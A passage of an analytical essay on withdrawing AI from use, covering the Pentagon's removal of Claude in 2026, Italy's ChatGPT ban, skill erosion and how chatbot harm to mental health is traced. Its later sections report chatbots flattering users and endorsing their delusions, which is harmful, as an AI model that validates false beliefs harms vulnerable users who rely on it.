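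Elsewhere in the department, staff used Claude to search large sets of data, and many wrote software with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Two people cited by Air Force Times in March said some of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated steps) came from Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model. Claude didn't control any weapons. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official, described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software.

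A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Most of the time would go on disconnecting each integration separately and getting any replacement through the security reviews required before it could be used on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office in the department takes months. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

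The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, put the order into writing on 6 March, giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The memo, which CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* made public, allowed exemptions only for critical work "where no viable alternative exists". Davies reserved them for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Units seeking an exemption also had to submit a plan to limit the risk.

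These conditions closely resemble the Montreal Protocol's test for essential uses, which required a necessary function, no feasible alternative and every reasonable step to minimise harm. Under the Protocol, a country had to persuade the other members, whereas here the department that depended on Claude judged its own requests.

### How the removal went

Many users did not want to give Claude up. Air Force Times quoted an IT contractor who said career technical staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff delayed and kept creating workflows in Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to stall, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch quickly to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. Another official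 said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Staff who lost Claude and had no equivalent sometimes fell back on older software and searched large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, a practice the same official described as wasteful. Excel could do the job, but more slowly and with more human labour, so it was not a drop-in substitute. How well people manage without any AI is a separate problem from how fast they can switch models.

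The department could specify exactly what it wanted removed (everything Anthropic supplied), but contractors had trouble finding it. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm might not know that a program it had bought sent requests to Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes even the inventory as potentially complex. The orders also took time to reach contractors. The Air Force did not issue its own instruction until 21 May, although it was less than a page long, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July.

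The deadline moved twice, from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Hegseth's announcement allowed six months. Davies's first memo allowed 180 days, and on 2 April she signed an almost identical one that restarted the 180 days.

Meanwhile, the department was preparing replacements. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached agreements later. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing all three companies' models for classified systems. On unclassified networks, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

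On 10 September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" but did not give a date. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March, when one of its colonels said it would not use Claude in Maven. But if rival models were still being tested for classified systems in June, the main change to Maven probably came in late spring or summer.

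*Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) cites a BBC report that the department had completely stopped using Claude by 5 October. That date was 39 days after the original deadline and six days after the final one. The removal took a little over seven months.

This was much faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. His estimate probably reflected the normal pace of certification, but the department was fast-tracking the change on the defence secretary's orders. The 90% is less reliable, because it is a rough figure from the official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the department could manage without the company. It also measures only how much of the work had moved, not how well the work went afterwards.

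Accounts conflict on whether the replacement models are as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In March, however, the IT contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed between March and September, so both could have been right. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's portal, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is unfair to the replacement models.

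### What made Claude replaceable

The department managed this within months because other companies had already built models that could do similar work. Palantir says its software can work with many models, and its commercial customers can choose one from a catalogue. But Claude had been the only choice on classified networks. CSIS quotes Michael as saying he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily", because connecting a model to protected systems takes a lot of work. The other models still needed security clearance and integration, which an order with a deadline could speed up.

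Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model and said the department would now use several. This is sensible protection against losing one supplier and would make it easier to remove a single model next time, but it doesn't reduce the department's reliance on AI. An organisation can become better at switching models while becoming less able to work without AI. After the removal, the department had more suppliers of frontier models than before, and its 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

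The case may overstate the difficulty of removing a model in one respect. The department's reason for removing Claude was not that users had found it dangerous. Many thought it was the best tool they had, and some expected a settlement or a court ruling to bring it back. Staff who believed that a model was sabotaging their work would have had less reason to stall. On the other hand, a defence secretary can give orders to the whole department and make compliance a condition of its contracts. A government that told thousands of unrelated businesses to stop using a model would have less control, and many of those businesses would have fewer engineers to make the change.

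Anthropic also did not cut the department off. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat, and talked of a "smooth transition". The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran while it prepared the alternatives. If a model were so dangerous that it had to be stopped the same day, its users would have to do without it until a replacement was ready.

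### When the rival model has the same fault

Changing suppliers removes a hazard only if the new supplier's model does not have it. The new model may share the hazard, because the leading companies build their models in broadly similar ways, from overlapping text and with related training methods. All of their models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so no choice of supplier would have rid the department of that problem. If a dangerous property were common to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, an order like Hegseth's would leave the department with no frontier model to move to.

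A buyer who leaves one supplier over a particular feature can soon find something similar at the next. The department had objected to Anthropic's limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI at first accepted the department's demand for flexibility, but Scientific American reports that it hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. The department evidently found OpenAI's terms acceptable, so they may have differed from Anthropic's in ways that mattered.

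A replacement can also introduce new faults. Each model makes different kinds of mistakes, and experienced users learn which answers to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), worried that after the change users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias at first. The people who had relied on Claude most would have the most to relearn. This resembles the move from CFCs to HFCs on a small scale, since a product that solves a known problem can create another that nobody is checking for.

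Chemists looking for substitutes for CFCs knew that the chlorine in them destroyed ozone, so they could look for similar molecules without it. HFCs contain no chlorine and kept most of the properties that made CFCs useful. It is much less clear that anyone could remove what makes a frontier model dangerous and keep what makes it useful. Some faults, such as a habit of flattering the user, do seem separable from the model's usefulness, and a developer might train them away. But the understanding of software that lets a model break into well-defended computer networks also lets it find and repair the weaknesses in those networks. Removing the dangerous ability would remove much of what people use the model for, and the weaker model would be a poor substitute in the work where the stronger one was most valuable.

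### Whether regulation could produce safer substitutes

Supporters of letting governments withdraw general-purpose AI can reply that its substitutes look inadequate only because nobody has had a reason to develop them. The same was true of CFC substitutes before 1987. A ban above some level of capability would create customers for narrower models that do one kind of task and for ordinary rule-based software. No single substitute would have to do everything general-purpose AI does, since no single substitute replaced CFCs in all their uses either.

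Maven offers some evidence that narrower systems can do a great deal. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, which found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Palantir did not announce that it was bringing Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so most of this gain probably came from computer vision and from putting the data on one screen. Before Maven, analysts spent 97% of their time getting the data together, according to the founding director of the project behind it. Ordinary software solved much of that problem. If the unnamed official's estimates are right, Maven without language models would have lost a fivefold gain in speed but kept the larger gain from computer vision.

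The Claude case supports the reply less than it appears to. The order probably brought OpenAI, Google and xAI onto classified networks much sooner than they would otherwise have arrived. But these companies were already selling frontier models, and the order gave them a new customer for the same kind of product without giving anyone a reason to make a safer kind.

A government could change that by banning the whole class, as the Montreal Protocol did. Substitutes would then probably appear first for common, easily specified tasks, such as transcribing speech, translating standard documents or finding tumours in scans, because a developer can spread the cost of such a system over many customers. Unusual tasks would be harder to cover. An officer who asks Claude to compare three reports in different formats may never need the same comparison again, and no company would build a product for it.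 General-purpose models are useful partly because they can handle requests that nobody anticipated, and narrow systems would leave many of these to people.

The costs of switching would also differ. Refrigerator makers could easily absorb the higher price of a new coolant, but an organisation that replaced one general model with twenty narrow systems would have to buy, connect and maintain all twenty. In an organisation like the Defense Department, each might also need its own certification. Frontier developers might not profit from the change as DuPont did. Only a few firms knew how to make HFCs, but a great many can write ordinary software or train a small model, so the companies that lost their main product would face far more competition in the replacement market.

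Narrow systems can also be dangerous. MAGIC would not restrict them if they stayed below its limit on training computation. But if the hazard is an ability to break into computers, a model that only writes and tests software might have that ability. To avoid repeating the history of HFCs, a regulator would have to test whether substitutes posed the hazard that led to the ban, or other hazards, before organisations rebuilt their work around them.

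## Working without AI after relying on it

If nothing similar replaces a withdrawn AI system, people have to do its work themselves or leave it undone. Some staff at the US Defense Department went back to spreadsheets when they lost Claude. How much an organisation loses depends partly on how well its people can still do the work, and they may do it worse than before they had AI.

### A simple model of the loss

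For any task, let A be the output with AI and N the output people could manage without it now. The loss from removing AI is A − N, added up over every task. If B is the output people managed before they adopted AI, the loss on each task has two parts:

A − N = (A − B) + (B − N)

A − B is the gain from adopting AI. B − N is how much unaided output has fallen since then because skills have faded or staff have left.

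Suppose an insurance office with ten clerks adopts AI and then lets two of them go. The table shows the office's weekly output in thousands of dollars. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Before AI (B) | With AI (A) | Without AI now (N) | Loss (A − N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Disputed claims | 30 | 35 | 24 | 11 |
| Letters and records | 10 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
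| Total | 100 | 160 | 72 | 88 |

Switching off the AI would cost the office $88,000 a week and leave it producing 28% less than before it had AI. Of that loss, $60,000 is the gain the AI brought, and $28,000 is output the office could once produce without AI but no longer can. Having eight clerks instead of ten accounts for $20,000 of the $28,000. The other $8,000 comes from the remaining clerks being slower at routine claims, which the software had been handling. They have kept their skill at disputed claims because they still settle those largely by themselves. The office could recover the $28,000 by hiring two clerks and retraining the others, but it could not recover the $60,000 without AI.

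Either part can also be negative. Removing the AI helps if it makes so many mistakes that people did better before they had it. If people have learned from the AI, they may now do better without it than they used to. The sum also assumes that the clerks keep dividing their time as before. They would probably neglect the letters to keep up with the claims, so the real loss would be somewhat less than $88,000.

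Relying on a chemical can also erode the older methods it replaced. Before households had refrigerators, companies delivered ice to their doors, but that trade had almost vanished by 1987. If governments had banned CFCs with no other coolant available, households could not simply have gone back to ice. Other coolants were available, so nobody had to find out how well people could manage without refrigeration.

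### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Two research teams have studied what happened when people in Italy suddenly lost ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off access on 31 March 2023, four months after the chatbot's launch, and restored it four weeks later. Both teams used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare developers in Italy with developers in nearby countries who still had ChatGPT.

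The earliest and largest estimate came within three weeks of the ban, when *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. This figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program for others to download. On an average day 2.4% of the developers published one, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and even their total activity on the site showed no clear change. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost time setting these up.

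A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 developers for four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall they found no significant change in output, although Italian developers resolved fewer of the bug reports and requests that GitHub calls issues. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. For the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to do some recorded work, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The effect then shrank. The economists attribute the improvement to ChatGPT often giving wrong answers that beginners were slow to notice, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have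 been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks spanning Italy's ChatGPT ban, and counted the projects each developer started, the changes they made to code and the changes they proposed to others. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, which they treat as the gain from having access. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

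### Why the estimates conflict

The two papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky cover overlapping days, so the ban cannot have had a different effect in each. They differ in whom they include and what they count. A release may take weeks of work, and a developer who delays one by a few days has lost very little. Counting every change to the code catches smaller disruptions, but it gives a trivial correction the same weight as a major new feature.

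Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that successive AI tools had raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. If removing AI simply reversed these gains, code changes would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. A government could cite either figure as the effect of withdrawal, but the smaller one is closer to what users of the software would notice.

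The studies' different lengths may partly explain why they disagree about beginners. A beginner might benefit for two days from not chasing wrong answers and still get less done over a month. But Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of about 8% in the first week alone, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall, so length can't be the only reason. The teams also defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky included anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues included only the newest quarter of theirs.

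Neither team could measure a complete loss of AI. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code, still worked in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2% for projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% for projects in languages it did not support. They regard these as similar, and the difference could be chance, but one would expect a smaller fall in the supported languages if some people had switched to Copilot. To rule out the effect of VPNs, they repeated the analysis for the first week alone, assuming that few people would have installed one so soon. But Kreitmeir and Raschky's search data suggest that many people looked for one within days. The 6.4% figure is also an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so the effect was probably considerably larger for people who relied on it and really lost access.

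*Beyond Code* is the better guide to withdrawal because it covers the whole of Italy's ChatGPT ban and the month after it. The paper reports that Italian developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more after the ban than before it, and counts this as a benefit of ChatGPT. This result is less convincing than some of the others because the developers also had ChatGPT before the ban, so access alone cannot explain the increase.

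The ban also came too early for the studies to measure erosion. After four months, few developers can have lost their programming skills, and few employers can have reorganised their staff around a chatbot. The studies therefore mostly estimate A − B, the gain from adoption, and they do so for a much weaker system than those in use now.

### Developers who would not work without AI

By 2026 some developers were unwilling to give up AI even for an experiment. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial that August with 57 developers. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI.

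In February, METR (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another compared programming without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but it thinks developers declined mainly because they had come to expect more of AI.

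In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, though both estimates are also consistent with no gain. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the data are those for which AI was expected to help most. A compulsory withdrawal would include them, so trials with volunteers probably underestimate how much it would slow work. The underestimate will grow as people become more attached to the tools.

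Someone who refuses to work without AI may still work well without it. METR's first trial found that developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up could be quite unreliable. Some of those who stayed away may have been avoiding tedium more than lost output. Their reluctance would still matter to a government planning a withdrawal, because people who expect to be miserable without a product will oppose its removal whether or not they are right.

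### Four days without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten heavy users in South Korea coped when they gave up language models for four working days. They wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use a model. Most were students, and the others included a junior software developer, an English teacher and a DJ.

Participants managed largely by doing less or accepting lower quality. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Others put tasks off until the study was over, and an English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding materials took much longer. Several disliked asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, although two who did ask found people more helpful than a chatbot. Participants also said they understood their work better and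 felt more ownership of it.

All ten participants said that using language models had hindered their learning. The junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. For her, B does not exist. Her situation will become more common as people enter jobs in which AI has always been available. Oh and colleagues argue that the difficulties arise because people have reorganised their work around AI, and should not count as personal failings. The ten volunteers were chosen for their dependence, so the study shows what kinds of problem can arise but not how common they are.

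Some of the difficulty may come from surprise. In a small laboratory experiment in 2026, researchers gave 71 American undergraduates timed reasoning and writing tests. One group had ChatGPT throughout, one never expected it, and one was promised it and then lost it to a staged technical fault. According to preliminary results, the students who lost it wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected it. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers afterwards from what the researchers told them was an advanced AI model. None of them can have lost any skill in a single session, so if the result holds up in a larger sample, the disappointment or the change of plan must have caused the difference. These effects should be much smaller when people know about a withdrawal in advance.

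### Outages and postponed work

AI services fail often enough that researchers can compare many short outages. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 technology providers in 2025 and 2026 and matched it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where traders write programs that look for price differences between exchanges and trade on them automatically. Because the blockchain records both new programs and trades, Wu could separate the outages' effect on building software from their effect on running it.

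On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program was a third below normal. It fell by the same amount two days later, probably because the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage of writing. Three days after the outage it was 23% above normal, though that could be chance. Over the four days it was about 15% below normal, so traders seem to have postponed some of the work and lost the rest.

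During outages, the programs already in use went on exploiting price differences at 99% of their normal rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell, but Wu could not establish why. The traders evidently used AI to write their programs but did not need it to run them. Many organisations may be in the same position with software that AI has written for them. If AI were withdrawn, that software would work at first, but problems would arise later, when someone had to repair or update it without AI.

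### Whether skills fade

There is evidence that people can both lose and gain skills by using AI. Wu cites a 2025 study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned better ways of working from it. In the model's terms, N was higher than B.

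Doctors in Poland seem to have become worse at finding precancerous growths without AI after they began using it. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 on four centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards, a drop of about a fifth within months. The result is worrying because finding these growths saves lives, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

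The way the AI helps may explain the contrast. The support assistant suggested replies that agents could read, remember and reuse. The colonoscopy software marks suspicious spots on the screen, which may leave doctors with less practice at noticing such spots themselves. If this is right, skills will erode most where AI takes over the part of a job that people can learn only by doing it repeatedly. But two studies are not enough to establish this, and neither followed people through years of reliance.

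### From short interruptions to a planned withdrawal

A phase-out over several years would differ from all these interruptions, sometimes for the better. Unlike an outage, it would give people time to practise, hire and simplify their procedures. With two years' notice, the insurance office could hire and train two clerks before switching off the AI. Its weekly output would then fall from $160,000 to about $100,000 rather than to $72,000, but it would have to pay two extra salaries during the overlap.

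On the other hand, people get through a short interruption by postponing tasks, using up finished work and waiting for the service to return, none of which would work for long. They may also switch to another AI tool, which they could not do if a government withdrew general-purpose AI. None of these studies covered an employer that had cut staff because of AI and then lost the AI, so they provide almost no information about such cuts, which were the largest part of the erosion in the invented example.

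Rebuilding a workforce can take longer than any schedule so far for withdrawing AI. A hospital can bring back a recently retired radiologist quickly, but training a new one takes about ten years from the start of medical school. During a long phase-out, young doctors would have to choose a speciality in which AI was still doing much of the work. Hospitals would also have to reserve some scans for them to read unaided, even if the AI read them better. The CFC phase-out didn't require similar preparation, because factories could train their workers on the new coolants while using them.

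The size of the loss also depends on how much is withdrawn. If a single model is withdrawn, the loss is mainly the time and money needed to switch to another. If one kind of use ends, the loss is confined to certain tasks, and people can still save time with AI on others. Withdrawing general-purpose AI would affect nearly all the tasks at once, and many employers would be looking for the same scarce staff. Their foreign competitors would lose AI too, whereas Italian firms had to compete with foreigners who still had ChatGPT when Italy blocked it. That would help individual firms keep their customers, but it would not reduce the total loss of output.

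### The algorithmic imprint

Switching a system off does not undo what it has already changed. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) call the effects that outlast a system its algorithmic imprint. They interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh about the grading of A-levels, the British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

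After the exam boards cancelled the exams in March 2020, they asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in every subject, with no ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades using the school's past results. It was a statistical formula, not a learning system like ChatGPT. Many Bangladeshi schools had no detailed records, because students there do most of their studying in the last two months before the exams. Schools had to improvise, and some set years' worth of old exam papers as tests.

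The results came out on 11 August and set off protests around the world. Six days later Cambridge, one of the two boards operating in Bangladesh, withdrew them and promised that no student would get less than the teacher's estimate. The grades of all 33 students in the study rose or stayed the same. But teachers had chosen their estimates to fit the ranking without ties that the algorithm required, and all of them said they would have graded differently without it. Nobody asked them to redo their estimates, so the ranking still influenced the final grades after the algorithm was abandoned.

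Even so, the exam boards did more than most owners of abandoned systems. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied where an owner dropped an algorithm already in use, the owner did not review the decisions made with it. People who had been wrongly refused something had to live with the result or challenge it themselves.

If an organisation withdrew a general-purpose model after years of use, the model's output would remain in contracts, medical notes and software, and the staff who inherited these might not know which parts it had written. CFCs also keep damaging the ozone layer long after production stops, but their chlorine gradually leaves the stratosphere without anyone's help. The organisation would have to find and correct the model's mistakes one at a time, and it could do so only if it had recorded where it used the model.

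## Tracing harm to its cause

A government needs evidence that a product does enough harm to justify the burden its withdrawal would put on people. Attribution means showing that a product caused a particular harm, or a share of all such harms. To award damages to a family, a court has to decide whether the product harmed a particular person. A regulator can act on the share alone, even if nobody can tell which cases the product caused.

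### How scientists traced harm to chemicals

In the ozone and lead cases, scientists had a quantity to measure. British instruments in Antarctica had recorded the ozone overhead since the 1950s. At sea-level pressure, that ozone would have formed a layer about 3 millimetres thick in the Octobers of the 1960s, but only about 2 millimetres thick by 1984. Lead stays in the blood long enough for a laboratory to measure it. The US national health survey found that the average fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1980, while refiners roughly halved the lead they put into petrol. This parallel fall would be hard to explain unless much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol.

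Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is extremely rare in the general population and hardly ever occurs without asbestos exposure. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* reports that Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, showed in 1964 that asbestos workers had significantly more of it. A doctor who finds mesothelioma in a retired insulation worker can therefore be almost sure that asbestos caused it. Lung cancer in the same worker is harder to attribute, because he may also have smoked.

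Researchers also check for a dose-response relationship, in which people with more exposure fall ill more often or more severely. This helps to rule out other explanations, because anything else that made asbestos workers ill would also have to affect workers in the dustiest jobs most.

### The four steps of the Red Book

In the 1970s, American agencies often reached very different estimates of a chemical's danger from the same studies, because they made different assumptions. Congress wanted a common method, and in 1983 the National Academy of Sciences published a report on risk assessment that became known as the Red Book. It set out four steps:

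1. **Hazard identification:** can the substance cause the harm at all?
2. **Dose-response assessment:** how does the chance of harm change with the amount?
3. **Exposure assessment:** how many people take in the substance, how much of it, and for how long?
4. **Risk characterisation:** given the other three answers, how much harm should we expect, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The report kept these steps separate from the decision about what to do, so that officials could not present a political choice as a scientific finding. This separation did not end the arguments. Regulators have long assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at low doses, while critics argue that doses below some threshold are harmless. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, such assumptions can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. In May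 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption. The order cited no supporting evidence, according to the essay.

### From relative risk to a share of cases

Suppose that each year 100 out of every 10,000 people get a disease without exposure to some product, and 130 out of every 10,000 get it with exposure. The relative risk, RR, is 130/100, or 1.3. Of the 130 cases, 30 would not have occurred without the product, which is 23%. In general, if the product really causes the difference,

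share of cases among exposed people due to the exposure = (RR − 1)/RR

At a relative risk of 2, the exposure accounts for 50% of cases among exposed people. If asbestos workers got mesothelioma fifty times as often as other people, asbestos would account for 98% of their cases, which is why a disease that is rare without the exposure makes such good evidence.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of an illness, it more likely than not caused the illness in an exposed patient about whom we know nothing else. Some American courts have therefore required studies showing that a product more than doubles the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this test to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and ruled against two families who blamed it for birth defects.

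The threshold is a crude test. Its formula misses people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so earlier because of the exposure, and it relies on an average. Suppose a product quadruples the risk for one person in ten and does not change it for the rest. If everyone started with the same risk, the overall relative risk would be 1.3, well below the threshold. But for the vulnerable tenth it would be 4, and the product would have caused 75% of their cases. A court that knew only the average would reject claims it should accept. This matters for chatbots because the people they are thought to harm most are a vulnerable minority.

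### What makes AI harm harder to measure

Selikoff could compare asbestos workers with people who did not work with asbestos. For AI, such a comparison group still exists but is shrinking. In a spring 2025 survey of 20,847 US adults, 54% said they had never used AI (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*). Less than a year later, ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users. People who still avoid AI also differ from those who use it. In the survey, daily users were more often young, male, well paid and highly educated. Some people are exposed to AI without knowing it, for example when an employer's software ranks their job applications.

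The product also changes while researchers study it. A molecule of CFC-12 made in 1985 was identical to one made in 1931, but GPT-5 had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model by the time Perlis and colleagues published their results. A developer can always reply that a study describes an old model, which will sometimes be fair but needs checking. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 handled mental-health concerns better than earlier models. But PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* reports that when psychiatric researchers gave ChatGPT prompts containing delusions, they found no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the rate of inappropriate responses.

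Chlorine destroys ozone regardless of what people decide, whereas a chatbot's words do harm only through what a person does after reading them. Two people may respond to the same reply in opposite ways. Causation can also run in reverse, because people in distress may use a chatbot more often, and what they write influences its answers.

There is no agreed unit of dose for AI use. A blood-lead level of 10 means the same whether the lead came from paint or petrol, but an hour with a chatbot could be spent translating or discussing a conspiracy. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. But students who used it to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly more. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger builds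 up over days or weeks of conversation and rarely appears at a single tipping point. If so, neither the number of hours nor the worst single reply would be a good measure of exposure.

The companies hold most of the evidence. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*. Among 900 million users, those shares would be 630,000 and 1.35 million people. The figures indicate how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it helps or harms them. Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was undermining users' judgement. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* reports that one conversation in 1,300 "led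 to reality distortion", but the researchers measured the potential for distortion, not what users came to believe. The companies can read the conversations but not their users' medical records, and the hospitals that hold those records seldom see the conversations.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of reported incidents can rise because AI has become more harmful, because more people use it, or because journalists report more cases, so counting incidents doesn't solve the problem of tracing harm to its cause. They searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from three database entries that each covered many people,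 one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

Reporting laws do little to fill the gap. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law applies to only a few developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

### Chatbots, psychosis and depression

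Many people now suspect that chatbots can worsen delusions, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for evidence in surveys, hospital records and individual cases.

In the survey that Perlis and colleagues analysed, at least moderate depression affected 32.0% of people who used AI daily and 25.9% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, income and similar differences, the researchers estimated that daily users had 29% higher odds of depression. Odds ratios overstate relative risk when a condition is this common, and the raw percentages give a relative risk of 1.24. If AI caused the whole difference, it would account for 19% of the depression among daily users. Because a tenth of respondents used AI daily, that would be about 2% of all depression in the survey. The researchers stress that the results would look the same if depression led people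 to use AI more.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Other patients may have benefited from using chatbots, for instance to understand their symptoms. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* explains that doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients who happened to mention one. This means that 38 out of 54,000 is not a meaningful rate. Some of the 38 might also have got worse without using a chatbot.

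*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. Two-thirds of all the reports involved ChatGPT, which may only reflect its popularity.

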